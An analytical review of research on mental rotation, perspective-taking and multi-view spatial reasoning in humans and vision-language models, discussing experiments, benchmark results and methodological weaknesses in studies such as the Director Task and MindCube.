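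As the angle grew, people became slower and somewhat less accurate. The models' accuracy fell more steeply, especially beyond 75°. People's response time and the models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.88 across the angles, so the models tended to do worse at the angles where people took longer.

This number is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only ten data points, at angles from 0° to 90° in steps of 10°. Human response times and model errors both rise with the angle, so they will be strongly correlated even if they rise for unrelated reasons. For example, people might take longer because they rotate the letter in their minds, while a model might make more mistakes because it saw few tilted letters in training.

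Budny and colleagues explain the correlation differently. They think the models lack "visually grounded serial processing", the ability to work through an image in a series of steps. On this account, a model can reason step by step in words, but this doesn't help with operations that are hard to describe.

A counting task in the same study supports this explanation better than the correlation does. When the shapes were separate and had different colours, the models counted correctly 91.3% of the time if they answered directly, 96.0% if they reasoned in words first, and 99.7% if they were reasoning models. When the shapes overlapped and had the same colour, the three scores were 43.9%, 41.3% and 43.9%. Reasoning in words apparently helps only when a model can refer to each item, as in "the red one".

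The researchers tested the explanation more directly by letting o3 use software that could crop and rotate the images. They gave it 100 of the harder rotation trials, with angles from 90° to 270°.

| Who answered | Correct on the harder rotation trials |
|---|---|
| People | 75.2% |
| Models answering directly | 47.8% |
| Models reasoning in words first | 47.3% |
| Reasoning models | 48.4% |
| o3 with image tools | 88.8% |

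The last score is well above the human score on the same kind of trial, though Budny and colleagues somewhat overstate it by calling it "near-perfect". The score comes from a single model, tested on a small number of trials through the ChatGPT interface.

The gain suggests that o3 could compare two letters once they were aligned, and that turning them was the hard part. Budny and colleagues treat it as causal evidence that the models lack step-by-step visual processing. But the software can turn a picture by any angle with a single command, so a model that could compute the turned letter all at once would presumably do just as well without a series of small steps. The tools supply one particular operation rather than a general ability to work through an image. They helped little with counting overlapping shapes, where o3 scored 10.0% with identical colours and 28.0% with different ones.

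### A network built to imitate mental rotation

Khazoum and colleagues built a neural network that solves mental rotation problems by turning an internal representation of the object. To decide how it should work, they first studied people in virtual reality. Nineteen participants compared pairs of cube figures like Shepard and Metzler's, with one figure rotated in depth by 0°, 60°, 120° or 180° relative to the other. In half of the sessions, participants could only look at the figures. In the others, they could turn one figure with a thumbstick, but it disappeared while turning, so they had to decide in advance how far to turn it.

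The researchers excluded four participants with unusually slow responses. The rest made about one turn per trial, averaging 73°. They usually stopped when the figures were within 45° of each other, without lining them up exactly. When they could only look at the figures, their response times varied widely, and some answers at large angles were very fast. Khazoum and colleagues therefore doubt that people always turn an imagined object at a steady 60° per second. They suggest that people can also jump to a new orientation and check whether the objects match.

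However, turning a figure by hand may not involve the same process as imagining it turning. When people could only look at the figures, they took longer at 180° than at 120°, but when they could turn them with the thumbstick, they took about the same time at both angles.

The network has three parts, which the researchers trained separately:

1. An encoder converts each picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers. It learns to do this in such a way that rotating the grid has the same effect as rotating the object.
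2. Another network reads the grid and describes the figure as a list of nine directions, one for each step from cube to cube.
3. A small network compares the two lists. It answers "same" or "mirror", or orders a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn. If it orders a turn, the program rotates one of the grids and goes back to step 2.

For example, a smaller figure with five cubes might have the list right, right, up, back. After a quarter turn around the vertical axis, the list becomes forward, forward, up, right. Further quarter turns give left, left, up, forward, and then back, back, up, left. The list for the mirror image is left, left, up, back, which matches none of these four. The network can therefore use such lists to tell a turned copy from a mirror image. Each list covers a 90° sector, so small differences in orientation don't matter.

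The network was right 96.1% of the time on figures it had not seen in training. People scored 91.1% when they could only look and 95.3% when they could use the thumbstick. When the network correctly recognised matching figures, it made an average of 0.00 turns at 0°, 0.71 at 60°, and 1.03 at both 120° and 180°.

These averages follow largely from the 90° sectors. Two views 60° apart fall into different sectors about two-thirds of the time, so the network must turn on roughly that share of trials. Views 120° or 180° apart are always in different sectors, and one command is enough for either.

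If each turn takes a fixed time, the network explains why people respond more slowly at 60° than at 0°, and more slowly at 120° than at 60°. Khazoum and colleagues call this increase approximately linear, although the first 60° adds more than twice as many turns as the next 60°. The network can't explain why people take even longer at 180°. The researchers suggest that large turns might take the brain longer than small ones, but that would bring back much of the gradual process the jumps were supposed to replace.

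The network also didn't make the same mistakes as people. The researchers compared the mistakes of two groups of participants who had seen the same 550 trials. Their measure is 0 when two groups share only as many mistakes as chance would predict and 1 when their mistakes coincide completely. The two human groups scored 0.163 with each other, while the network scored 0.01 with one group and 0.08 with the other.

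Both human groups and the network were so accurate that these scores depend on very few trials. The reported accuracies correspond to 21 mistakes in one human group and 29 in the other, and a score of 0.163 means that the groups shared five mistakes. The network made 21 mistakes and shared one with the first group and three with the second. Chance would produce about one shared mistake in each comparison. These results give no reason to think that the network fails on the same trials as people, but a few different answers would have changed them considerably.

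Khazoum and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time to find out which were necessary. A version trained to compare the two lists without turns was right 97.0% of the time, slightly more often than the full network. Turning helped only when they reduced the comparing network to a single layer. That version scored 96.1% with turns and 86.2% without.

A network can therefore pass Shepard and Metzler's test without rotating anything. Khazoum and colleagues aren't sure why people would use mental rotation when the task doesn't require it. One suggestion is that by rotating an object, people also learn how far apart the two orientations are, not just whether the objects are the same or different.

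The researchers also trained ordinary image-recognition networks, with no three-dimensional grid, to compare pairs of pictures. These networks were almost perfect on the figures used in training but fell to chance on new figures turned in depth, though they could handle turns in the picture plane. This is a problem for Budny and colleagues' explanation, because their letters also turned only in the picture plane, and judging such pairs evidently doesn't require a series of visual steps, at least for a network trained on the task. General-purpose vision-language models may never have had comparable training.

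None of these networks learned the task the way people do. The three parts of the main network needed tens of thousands of training examples or more, all of cube figures, and the network can't handle any other kind of shape.

### What children's looking times show

Psychologists have reported mental rotation in babies as young as three months. Babies can't say whether two objects match, so the evidence comes from how long they look. In a common version of the test, a baby watches a cube figure swing back and forth through 240°. The baby then sees either the same figure or its mirror image turning through the remaining 120°. If babies look longer at one than at the other, they must be able to tell them apart.

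Aubret and Triesch (2025), in *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, asked whether simple recognition could produce the same results. They trained a neural network on about 219,000 videos of everyday objects from changing viewpoints, roughly as a crawling child might see them. The network learned to represent successive views of an object in similar ways, but it had no way to turn one view into another.

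For the cube figures, the researchers looked for the closest match between the views in the first part of the test and those in the second. When the two ranges of views were no more than 20° apart, as in most studies with babies, the network usually found a closer match for the original figure than for its mirror image. Even comparing the pictures pixel by pixel gave a similar pattern. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the average similarity of all the views instead of the closest match.

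With larger gaps, the network began to treat the mirror image as more similar. A comparable change occurred in an earlier study of nine-month-olds, who looked longer at the mirror image when the gap was 1° and at the familiar figure when it was 54°. The researchers thought the babies' preference had switched from new things to familiar ones. Aubret and Triesch suggest that the familiar figure may have looked newer from that angle.

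The researchers then gave the network single views of the cube figures, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. It could tell the original from the mirror image only when the angle was below about 50°. Its preference for the correct figure fell almost linearly as the angle increased (correlation −0.96). Two views of an object become less alike as the angle between them grows, so a straight line can appear without any rotation. Although this line describes similarity rather than response time, it is a reason for caution about inferring rotation when a model's accuracy falls steadily with the angle, as it did for Budny and colleagues.

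In another test for young children, an experimenter covers a toy on a turntable, turns it and then uncovers it. Children aged 14 to 16 months looked longer when the toy was facing the wrong way, as if they had imagined the turn. The 14-month-olds did so only if they had played with the turntable beforehand. Aubret and Triesch trained their network to estimate the turn between two views, then compared its estimate with the actual turn. With common objects, this method identified the correct view almost every time at most angles. A child could therefore pass the test by noticing that the two views don't fit the turn, without imagining how the toy should look.

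When the researchers replaced the common objects with cube figures, the network failed at angles above about 10°. They conclude that children might need mental rotation for figures like these. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the network had trained only on common objects and the wrong answer was now a mirror image instead of an object turned in the wrong direction. Cube figures also don't strictly require rotation, since Khazoum and colleagues trained a network to answer without turning them, although no child gets that much practice with such figures.

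Aubret and Triesch don't rule out that young children can rotate objects mentally, and they recommend testing them with cube figures and angles of more than 20°, where simple recognition fails. The evidence is better from the age of four or five, when psychologists can measure children's response times and ask them how they solved the problem.

### Rotation tests published in 2026

A vision-language model might fail a rotation test because it can't recognise a turned object, or because it can't work out how an object would look after a turn. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (June 2026) tests these abilities separately, using 68 pairs of images whose meaning may change when turned upside down. A model has to read the original, read the turned version, and predict from the original alone what the turned version will show. If it can read both versions but can't make the prediction, the failure isn't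 explained by an inability to recognise the turned image.

The benchmark also includes text items, which can be answered by replacing each character with its upside-down form and reversing the order, so 16 becomes 91. A model could follow this rule in words without representing a turned image, much as people might solve a problem about a row of objects using rules instead of a mental layout. Success on these items would therefore be weaker evidence of mental rotation than success with the pictures.

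*Spatial-IQ*, a benchmark from July 2026, reports accuracy on mental rotation by 90° ranging from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. The models rank similarly at 180°. These scores can't be compared with those of Budny and colleagues, because a model that guessed would get about half of the questions right if the only answers were "same" and "mirror".

*Spatial-IQ* also measures how strongly success at 90° is related to success at 180° in the same scene, on a scale where 0 means no relation. The result was 0.39 for people, around 0.17 to 0.23 for most of the leading models, and 0.07 for Kimi, the lowest. People who can do one turn can often do the other, as one would expect if they use the same process for both. The weaker relation in the models could mean their methods are less consistent, but guessing would also weaken it.

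Some newer models can generate images as well as text, so they could in principle draw a turned object before answering. *MentisOculi* (February 2026) tests whether such pictures help models reason. Models could often solve a task in words and could at least sometimes draw a correct picture, but they failed to combine the two. *UniG2U-Bench* (March 2026) compared more than 30 models on a wider range of visual tasks and found much the same. Drawing a picture first typically made the answers worse, often because mistakes in the picture carried over.

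This may be why o3 gained so much from its tools in 2025. The software always rotated the letter correctly, whereas a model that draws its own picture must first work out the rotation itself. Video models have the same difficulty. Khazoum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such models did surprisingly well on many visual tasks without special training but failed at rotating objects.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Unison* (June 2026) includes problems in which a model is given the unfolded faces of a cube and must work out which colour will be on top after folding. The model draws an intermediate picture, then chooses among four answers. The paper concludes that models can simulate changes such as folding by generating images. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (January 2026) also argues for combining words and pictures, but it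 acknowledges that on an earlier benchmark, ROVER, pictures often helped little or not at all, and sometimes made results worse. It suggests that a model may need to draw several pictures while reasoning, whereas one earlier system could draw only one.

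## Perspective-taking in people and vision-language models

Walking a quarter of the way round a table gives a person the same view of it as staying seated while the table makes a quarter turn the other way. Perspective-taking and mental rotation therefore involve the same geometry. But in a perspective-taking test the imagined viewpoint usually belongs to another person, so the test-taker has to notice which way that person is facing and avoid answering from their own position.

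Vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 often gave the camera's view instead of another person's, or worked only for viewpoints that matched the camera's or were directly opposite. Some newer models do well on a simple version of one test, but a small change in the prompt can reverse their answers.

### From three mountains to two levels

In a study published in 1948, Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder showed children a model of three mountains and asked how the experimenter saw it from another position. Young children tended to give their own view, and Piaget described them as egocentric. But the task requires several abilities, and a child may fail because they don't realise that the experimenter sees something different, or because they can't work out which mountain would hide another from that position.

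John Flavell and his colleagues later distinguished two levels of the ability. *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) describes two tests that separate them. In the first, a child saw a cat on one side of a card while an adult saw a dog on the other, and three-year-olds could report that the adult saw a dog. In the second, a picture of a turtle lay flat, upright for the child and upside down for the adult, and three-year-olds could not report how it looked to the adult.

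The cat-and-dog task tests Level 1 perspective-taking, which is judging whether another person can see something. The turtle task tests Level 2, which is judging how something looks to another person. Children begin to succeed at Level 2 at around age four. By 2013, researchers had found Level 1 abilities in chimpanzees, goats, dogs and scrub-jays, but no sign of Level 2 in any of them.

A person can answer Level 1 questions with simple geometry, by tracing a straight line from someone's eyes to an object and checking whether anything is in the way. This doesn't require imagining the scene from that person's position. Samuel, Salo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Teleporting into walls?* that such methods are less useful for Level 2 questions. For example, a clear line between the adult and the turtle does not show that the turtle looks upside down to the adult.

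### How the angle affects people

The rotating-figure task tests both levels at different angles. It comes from *Similarities and differences in visual and spatial perspective-taking processes* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013). Participants saw a picture of a person in a room with a numeral nearby and answered one of four kinds of question:

| Question | Harder at larger angles? |
|---|---|
| Can the person see the numeral? | No |
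| Is it in front of the person or behind them? | No |
| Which numeral does the person see (for example, 6 or 9)? | Yes |
| Is it on the person's left or right? | Yes |

The angle is the difference between the directions the participant and the person in the picture face. It made no difference to the first two questions, which people can answer by following the person's line of sight. For the other two, people took longer as the angle grew, as they do in mental rotation. The effect of the angle therefore did not depend on whether a question was about seeing or about position, since each pair contains one of each. Researchers usually group "in front or behind" with Level 1 and "left or right" with Level 2.

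People could answer the Level 2 questions by imagining the scene turning, by imagining their own body moving to the other person's place, or by working out the new view without imagining bodily movement. To test whether the body is involved, Klaus Kessler and Lindsey Thomson had people turn their bodies while keeping their heads still, so that the picture looked the same. People did better on left-right questions when they had turned in the same direction as the figure in the picture. This should not happen if they only imagine the scene turning.

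Surtees and colleagues used the same method to compare left-right questions with questions about how a numeral looks. Participants rested their chins on a support and turned their feet about 60° to one side. For both kinds of question, difficulty rose linearly with the angle and depended on posture, though posture mattered more for left-right questions. People therefore seem to imagine moving their bodies even when they judge how something looks.

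Perspective-taking may not require movement itself. Ward, Ganis and colleagues (2022), in *Is implicit Level-2 visual perspective-taking embodied?*, asked people whether letters at various orientations were normal or mirror-reversed, while another person sat to the left or right of the letter. Participants spontaneously took that person's perspective, and did so just as much when a chin rest restricted their movement. This is compatible with the effect of posture, because someone who can't move can still imagine moving.

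The result bears on a longer dispute about which perspectives people take automatically. In 2010, Dana Samson and colleagues asked adults how many dots they could see on the walls of a pictured room. People answered more slowly when a figure in the room could see a different number, even though the figure was irrelevant to the question. Samson's group concluded that people quickly and involuntarily work out what others can see. Critics replied that the figure may just draw attention to one wall, and an arrow in its place has a similar effect. Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2020, calling perspective-taking "spontaneous but not automatic".

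For Level 2, Surtees, Samson and Apperly (2016) concluded in *Rapid and unintentional perspective-taking calculates whether something is seen* that people do not unintentionally work out how something looks to someone else. Ward's letters suggest that they sometimes do. The effect of angle is less controversial, because it appears when people deliberately take another's perspective.

### Four models and a rotating figure

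Researchers began giving such tests to vision-language models in 2024. Drew Linsley and colleagues adapted the three mountains task for a benchmark called 3D-PC. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) reports that neural networks tested on 3D-PC could judge depth and the order of objects but failed badly at both levels of perspective-taking. In 2024 and 2025, Gracjan Góral and colleagues adapted Samson's dot task and found that GPT-4o and older models had trouble even with Level 1. Bridget Leonard and colleagues gave GPT-4o the rotating-figure task in 2024, with only about eight trials per condition. GPT-4o failed when the figure's viewpoint differed from the camera's, and step-by-step reasoning helped only at 180°.

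In March 2026, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger version in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two models that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, o3 and o4-mini. All four could also use a tool for writing out their reasoning. The researchers made 15,000 pictures of a room from above, with a person in the centre who could face in any direction. Most pictures also had a symbol on the floor, such as 6 or p, that becomes a different symbol when upside down. Most pictures came with two questions, so each model answered 27,000 questions.

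The researchers also checked abilities that psychologists take for granted in people. The models named the symbol correctly on 82 to 91% of trials when asked how it looked in the picture, and correctly identified which side of the picture it was on in 85 to 100%. They had more trouble telling which way the person was facing, and failed so often in pilot tests that the researchers added an arrow along the person's line of sight. Even with the arrow, o3 correctly named the colour of the wall in front of the person on only 72% of trials and GPT-4o-mini on 40%, where guessing would give 25%. Excluding pictures in which the person faced a corner raised these scores to 80% and 44%.

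On the Level 1 questions, o4-mini was right at least 97% of the time when the two viewpoints were nearly the same or nearly opposite, and 81 to 84% of the time at angles in between. The accuracy of o3 was about 75% at every angle. Like people, o3 was unaffected by the angle, but it made many more mistakes, some of them invalid answers. GPT-4o scored between 67 and 79%, and GPT-4o-mini was close to chance at judging whether the symbol was in front or behind.

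The Level 2 questions asked how the symbol looked to the person, or whether it was on their left or right. Another question combined the two by showing two symbols and asking, for example, which one the person saw on their left.

| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it looks | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| | GPT-4o | 32% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
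| | o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| | o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |
| Left or right | GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| | o4-mini | 87% | 67% | 63% | 80% |
| | o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| Both | GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| | GPT-4o | 75% | 42% | 17% | 2% |
| | o4-mini | 80% | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| | o3 | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

GPT-4o-mini's scores are consistent with answering from the camera's viewpoint, which gives the right answer when the person shares that viewpoint and the wrong one when the person is opposite. GPT-4o showed the same pattern when judging left and right.

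The two reasoning models were most accurate at 0° and 180° and least accurate midway between them. Their accuracy forms an M shape when plotted over a full turn that starts and ends with the person facing sideways. People, by contrast, take longer as the angle grows, so 180° is the hardest case for them.

### Why a left-right swap produces an M

Prunty and colleagues think the reasoning models relied on a simple rule, keeping left and right as they are if the person faces the same way as the viewer and swapping them if the person faces the opposite way. The corresponding rule for symbols turns a 6 into a 9. Neither rule requires the model to imagine a rotation.

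Such a rule fails at angles in between because the symbol lay in front of the person, slightly to one side. When the person faces the top of the picture, a symbol on their right is also on the right of the picture. When they face the bottom, it is on the left of the picture, so swapping left and right gives the correct answer. But when they face the right-hand edge, the symbol is on the right of the picture whether it is to their left or their right, so keeping the picture's side and swapping it are each correct half the time.

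Because the symbol was always within a 60° cone in front of the person, this applies to every angle from 45° to 135°. A model that used only this rule would therefore score 50% on left-right questions in the two middle columns. The o3 model scored close to that, at 56% and 50%, but o4-mini scored 67% and 63%, so it must sometimes have used more than a swap.

The combined question is harder for such a rule because, when the person is opposite, a model has to swap sides to find the correct symbol and then turn that symbol upside down. With two symbols and two ways of reading each, guessing gives 25% accuracy, and both reasoning models scored close to that at the largest angles.

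Trouble reading the arrow probably caused some of these mistakes, but it doesn't easily explain the dip in the middle. The models misread the direction most often when the person faced a corner, at 45° or 135°. These angles are on the boundaries between columns, so the confusion should have lowered the outer scores about as much as the middle ones. GPT-4o and o4-mini did have particular trouble with people facing right on the Level 1 questions, but the reason is unclear.

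The instructions may also have encouraged swapping, because they told the models to pay attention to whether numbers appear as "6" or "9" depending on the viewing angle. If o3 and o4-mini turned symbols over unnecessarily as a result, that could explain why they often misread symbols from a viewpoint close to the camera's, where GPT-4o-mini was right 82% of the time. Prunty and colleagues' results are good evidence that the models didn't handle all angles in the same way, but they can't show how much better people would do on these pictures, because the human results came from earlier studies that didn't use them.

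A test at 180° alone could have missed this problem, and such a test can have other problems too. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 103 publicly available models on FlipSet, a set of pictures in which a toy monkey sits behind a card with a short string of letters or digits on it. The models had to say what the monkey sees. They averaged 9% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and about three-quarters of their answers repeated the string as the camera saw it.

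However, the FlipSet answer key may be wrong. It rotates the string 180 degrees, so "pond" becomes "puod". That would be right if the card lay flat between the camera and the monkey, as in Flavell's turtle task, but the paper describes an upright card with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would then see a blank card, or mirror writing if the card were transparent.

FlipSet's control questions are more informative. Twenty-four of the models averaged 90% when asked whether the monkey saw something different, but only 26% when asked to rotate the string without considering anyone's viewpoint. The researchers conclude that the models have both component abilities but fail to combine them. But 26% is barely better than guessing, which means that many of the models could barely do the rotation.

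### Knowing what someone sees and using it

The Director Task tests whether people use what they know about another person's view. Boaz Keysar and colleagues developed it in studies published in 2000 and 2003. A participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and some compartments have backs that block the director's view. The director asks for "the small candle". The smallest candle is in a blocked compartment, so the director must mean a larger one. Adults sometimes reach for the smallest candle anyway.

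The participant only has to know which candles the director can see, which is a Level 1 judgement. The difficulty is using that judgement when they can see a better match themselves. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which adults made more mistakes when following a director than when following a rule that excluded the same objects, so ignoring objects is not the only difficulty. The paper also mentions Paula Rubio-Fernández's objection that people can refer to things they can't currently see, such as keys in a closed drawer. Keysar's procedure avoided this problem by making clear that only objects both people could see were part of the game.

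Prunty and colleagues adapted the task with 8,000 four-by-four grids of compartments, each shown as a picture and as a text table. Some instructions, such as "the leftmost star from my point of view", also required swapping left and right, because the director was always opposite. Others were given "from your point of view", so a model couldn't succeed by swapping every time.

The best-known figure from the study is o3's fall from 97% to 37% when the director couldn't see one of the objects that fitted the description. But these scores include instructions with "leftmost" and "rightmost", so part of the fall comes from having to change left and right as well. The researchers also report scores without such instructions, which give a better estimate of how much the hidden object matters:

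| Model | With left-right changes: no hidden match | With left-right changes: hidden match | Without them: no hidden match | Without them: hidden match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 8% | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 13% | 61% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 66% | 17% | 93% | 50% |
| o3 | 97% | 37% | 98% | 59% |

On its own, a hidden object lowered o3's accuracy by about 39 points instead of 60. That is still a large effect, and vision is only part of the problem. In the text version, a hidden match reduced the models' average accuracy from 95% to 42%, even though the word "BLOCKED" marked every compartment that the director couldn't see into. By contrast, when nothing was hidden, o3's accuracy on the director's left and right stayed above 96%, so it could tell when to swap them and when not to.

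### The same task with newer models

In August 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave nine newer models a simpler Director Task (*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*). A partition on a table hid either the largest or the smallest of three coloured blocks from the director. The models were right 71% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but when the director asked for, say, the largest block, they moved the correct one only 12% of the time.

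The 12% average does not describe a typical model, because Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven in none. The models chose the hidden block on 78% of trials. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and six-year-olds 52%. The seven models that were also tested on scenes without a partition almost always chose the correct block in those scenes, so the failures were not due to confusion about size.

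The researchers then asked the models, in the same prompt, which blocks the director could see and which one to move. Average accuracy in choosing the block to move rose to 59%. GPT-5.5 went from zero correct out of twelve scenes to ten, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from zero to all twelve, while GPT-5.4 stayed at zero. This suggests that many models can work out what the director sees but don't take it into account unless they are asked about it.

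In October, however, Guo and colleagues found the opposite effect. They tested ten models on 160 scenes of numbered blocks, asking each question five times. The partition always hid the largest block from the director, who said, "move the largest block". The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model chose that hidden block. For the last column, the researchers also told the models that the director doesn't know about the blocks they can't see and refers only to those they can.

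| Model | Asked only which block it would move | Also asked what the director sees | Also told what the director means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.6 Terra usually answered the question about the director's view correctly and then moved a block that the director couldn't see. The question itself caused most of these apparent failures to use the director's perspective, since the model rarely chose that block when nobody asked about the director's view.

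Guo and colleagues suggest that after a question about the director's view, the models take the next question to be about their own view. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning supports this. In 318 of the 334 cases in which it chose the hidden block after being asked about the director's view, it had noted that the director couldn't see that block. It had often taken "the largest block" to mean the largest of all the blocks. Changing the last question to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced choices of the hidden block by 12 to 76 percentage points in six GPT models.

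Both studies tested GPT-5.5. When asked only which block to move, it answered correctly in none of Zhang's twelve scenes but 93% of the time in Guo's study. Asking about the director's view first helped it in Zhang's study and hurt it in Guo's. The studies used different labels, scenes and wording, and only Guo's models reasoned step by step before answering. Nobody has yet shown which difference was responsible. A single score on a Director Task is therefore weak evidence about a model's general ability to take another's perspective.

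Some recent models are much less sensitive to the question. GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 answers, even after the question about the director's view, and Grok 4.6 did so in about 2%. At least in simple scenes, these models rarely make the error that GPT-4o and o3 often made. But the director in these scenes always faces the model, so these results don't show how the newer models would perform at the angles between 45° and 135° that were hardest for o3.

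Even in the easier task, the six GPT models made mistakes after being told what the director meant, choosing the correct block between 53% and 96% of the time. In most of the remaining mistakes, they chose the visible block with the highest number on it, as if "largest" referred to the number, which is an ambiguity unrelated to perspective.

### Training a model to change viewpoint

The tests so far don't show whether a model fails because it can't detect which way a person is facing or because it doesn't use that information. Leonard and Murray (2026) investigated this in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* by training LLaVA-1.5-13B, a fairly small open model from 2023. Before this training, the model answered every left-right question in their main test correctly when a figure's viewpoint roughly matched the camera's, and every one incorrectly when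 the two viewpoints were opposed.

They added new tokens to the model's vocabulary in two versions, each inspired by an account of how people take another's perspective:

- The body tokens give the positions of a person's shoulders and hips in the image, followed by the direction of the torso, in one of eight categories. If the right shoulder is to the right of the left shoulder in the image, the person has their back to the camera.
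- The orientation tokens give the position of each object and the direction it faces, in one of ten categories. They also work for animals and chairs.

Leonard and Murray first trained LLaVA to produce these tokens for about 20,000 photographs. They then trained it to use the tokens, with a few hundred worked examples and a similar number of questions with short answers. As a control, they trained other copies of the model with the same information in ordinary words.

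They tested all the versions on pictures not used in training. These were their own computer-generated scenes, pictures of toy figures from Góral's Isle Bricks set, new photographs from the collection that had supplied the training images, and photographs from the 3DSRBench benchmark. Each score is the average of the results for direct answers and for answers with step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Body tokens | Body in words | Orientation tokens | Orientation in words |
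|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated scenes | 50% | 95% | 83% | 90% | 88% |
| Toy figures | 52% | 85% | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| New photographs | about 30% | 79% | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| 3DSRBench | 40% | 54% | 63% | 62% | 62% |

All four kinds of training helped, and the improvement extended to pictures quite different from the training photographs. The body tokens helped least on 3DSRBench, where many questions are about animals and furniture. The orientation tokens raised accuracy from 0% to 80% on opposed viewpoints in the computer-generated scenes, although the paper's text gives the gain as 30 points.

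Leonard and Murray's results don't support their conclusion that a model needs dedicated tokens to overcome the bias fully. Ordinary words did better than body tokens on both sets of photographs, and did as well or nearly as well as orientation tokens on every test. Each of the three outside tests had only 40 to 45 questions, so most of these differences amount to a few answers. The improvement may have come from the information about direction or simply from practice with questions about other viewpoints. Distinguishing these would require training a model on the same questions without information about direction.

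The researchers also searched the network for units that responded differently to matching and opposed viewpoints. They found many even before training, and the units' average activity changed gradually with the figure's angle. They infer that LLaVA already represents direction to some extent but doesn't organise the information in a way that lets it change viewpoint. The size of the improvement after a few hundred worked examples fits this explanation, but the long practice with the tokens could also have taught LLaVA to see direction better. The statistical test was also lenient enough to flag about one unit in twenty by chance. Even a unit that does respond to direction doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

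Bigverdi et al. (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, trained a model to generate the missing view, a picture of the scene from a marked position, before answering. The pictures were imprecise but usually kept the general layout. In one published example, the model placed an object on the wrong side.

LLaVA's training didn't require it to imagine the figure's view. In Leonard and Murray's test, the correct answer is the camera's left or right when the figure's viewpoint roughly matches the camera's, and the reverse otherwise. A model can therefore answer every question correctly by sorting figures into two groups and swapping left and right for one of them, and the body tokens make that sorting easy. The model with orientation tokens failed at 120°, near the point where the answer reverses, because it misclassified the figure's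 direction as a nearby one on the other side of that point. LLaVA seems to have learned much the same left-right swap that o3 and o4-mini already used, which didn't help them when the person in the picture faced sideways.

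## Assembling one scene from several views

In the perspective-taking tests, a model gets one picture and answers questions about the view from another position in it. In MindCube, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model gets several photographs of a scene, each showing only part of it, and answers questions about where things are relative to each other. A person would answer by combining the photographs into one layout.

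Most models scored close to chance on MindCube in 2025. By October 2026, a system that reconstructs the scene in 3D was within four points of the human score. But much of the improvement came from training on MindCube questions or from outside software, so it is weak evidence that neural networks now build spatial mental models.

### Three ways of moving the camera

MindCube has 21,154 multiple-choice questions about 3,268 images. The questions fall into three settings that differ in how the camera moves. Many researchers use only MindCube-Tiny, a sample of 1,050 questions with a different mix of settings.

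| Setting | What the camera does | Full set | MindCube-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Stays in one place and turns | 1,081 | 200 |
| Around | Moves around a row of objects, some of which hide others | 1,869 | 250 |
| Among | Moves around a central object that has other objects on all sides | 18,204 | 600 |

In one Among question, four photographs show the same black stool from four sides. Behind the stool are a desk in image 1, an office area in image 2, two chairs in image 3 and a grey sofa in image 4. The question asks what is to the right of the stool from the viewpoint of image 1. The scene looks like this from above, with the camera for image 1 pointing up the page:

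```
                desk
grey sofa    black stool    office area
              camera 1
             two chairs
```

The camera for image 2 is to the left of the stool and points right, so it shows the office area behind the stool. From the viewpoint of image 1, the office area is therefore to the right of the stool.

One can get the same answer without a layout by using the rule that whatever is behind the stool in one image is to its right in the previous image. Wang and colleagues use this rule in their solution to the question.

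A model can answer some Rotation questions by naming the main object in each photograph and doing simple arithmetic, without imagining a room. In one, the camera makes quarter turns clockwise and faces a signboard, a vanity unit, a staircase and a urinal in images 1 to 4. The question asks what is behind someone who faces the urinal and then turns 90° to the right. Turning right adds 1 to the image number and looking behind adds 2, which gives 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Subtracting 4 for the full circle gives image 3, the staircase.

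### MindCube's definition and Johnson-Laird's theory

Wang and colleagues take the term "spatial mental model" from Johnson-Laird, citing his 1980 article and 1983 book. They define it as an internal representation of the environment that supports consistent inferences about space, regardless of the current viewpoint. Their definition keeps the idea that people can read off relations nobody stated, but it doesn't require the representation to be iconic. A network that stored a list of relations and combined them with rules would also meet it.

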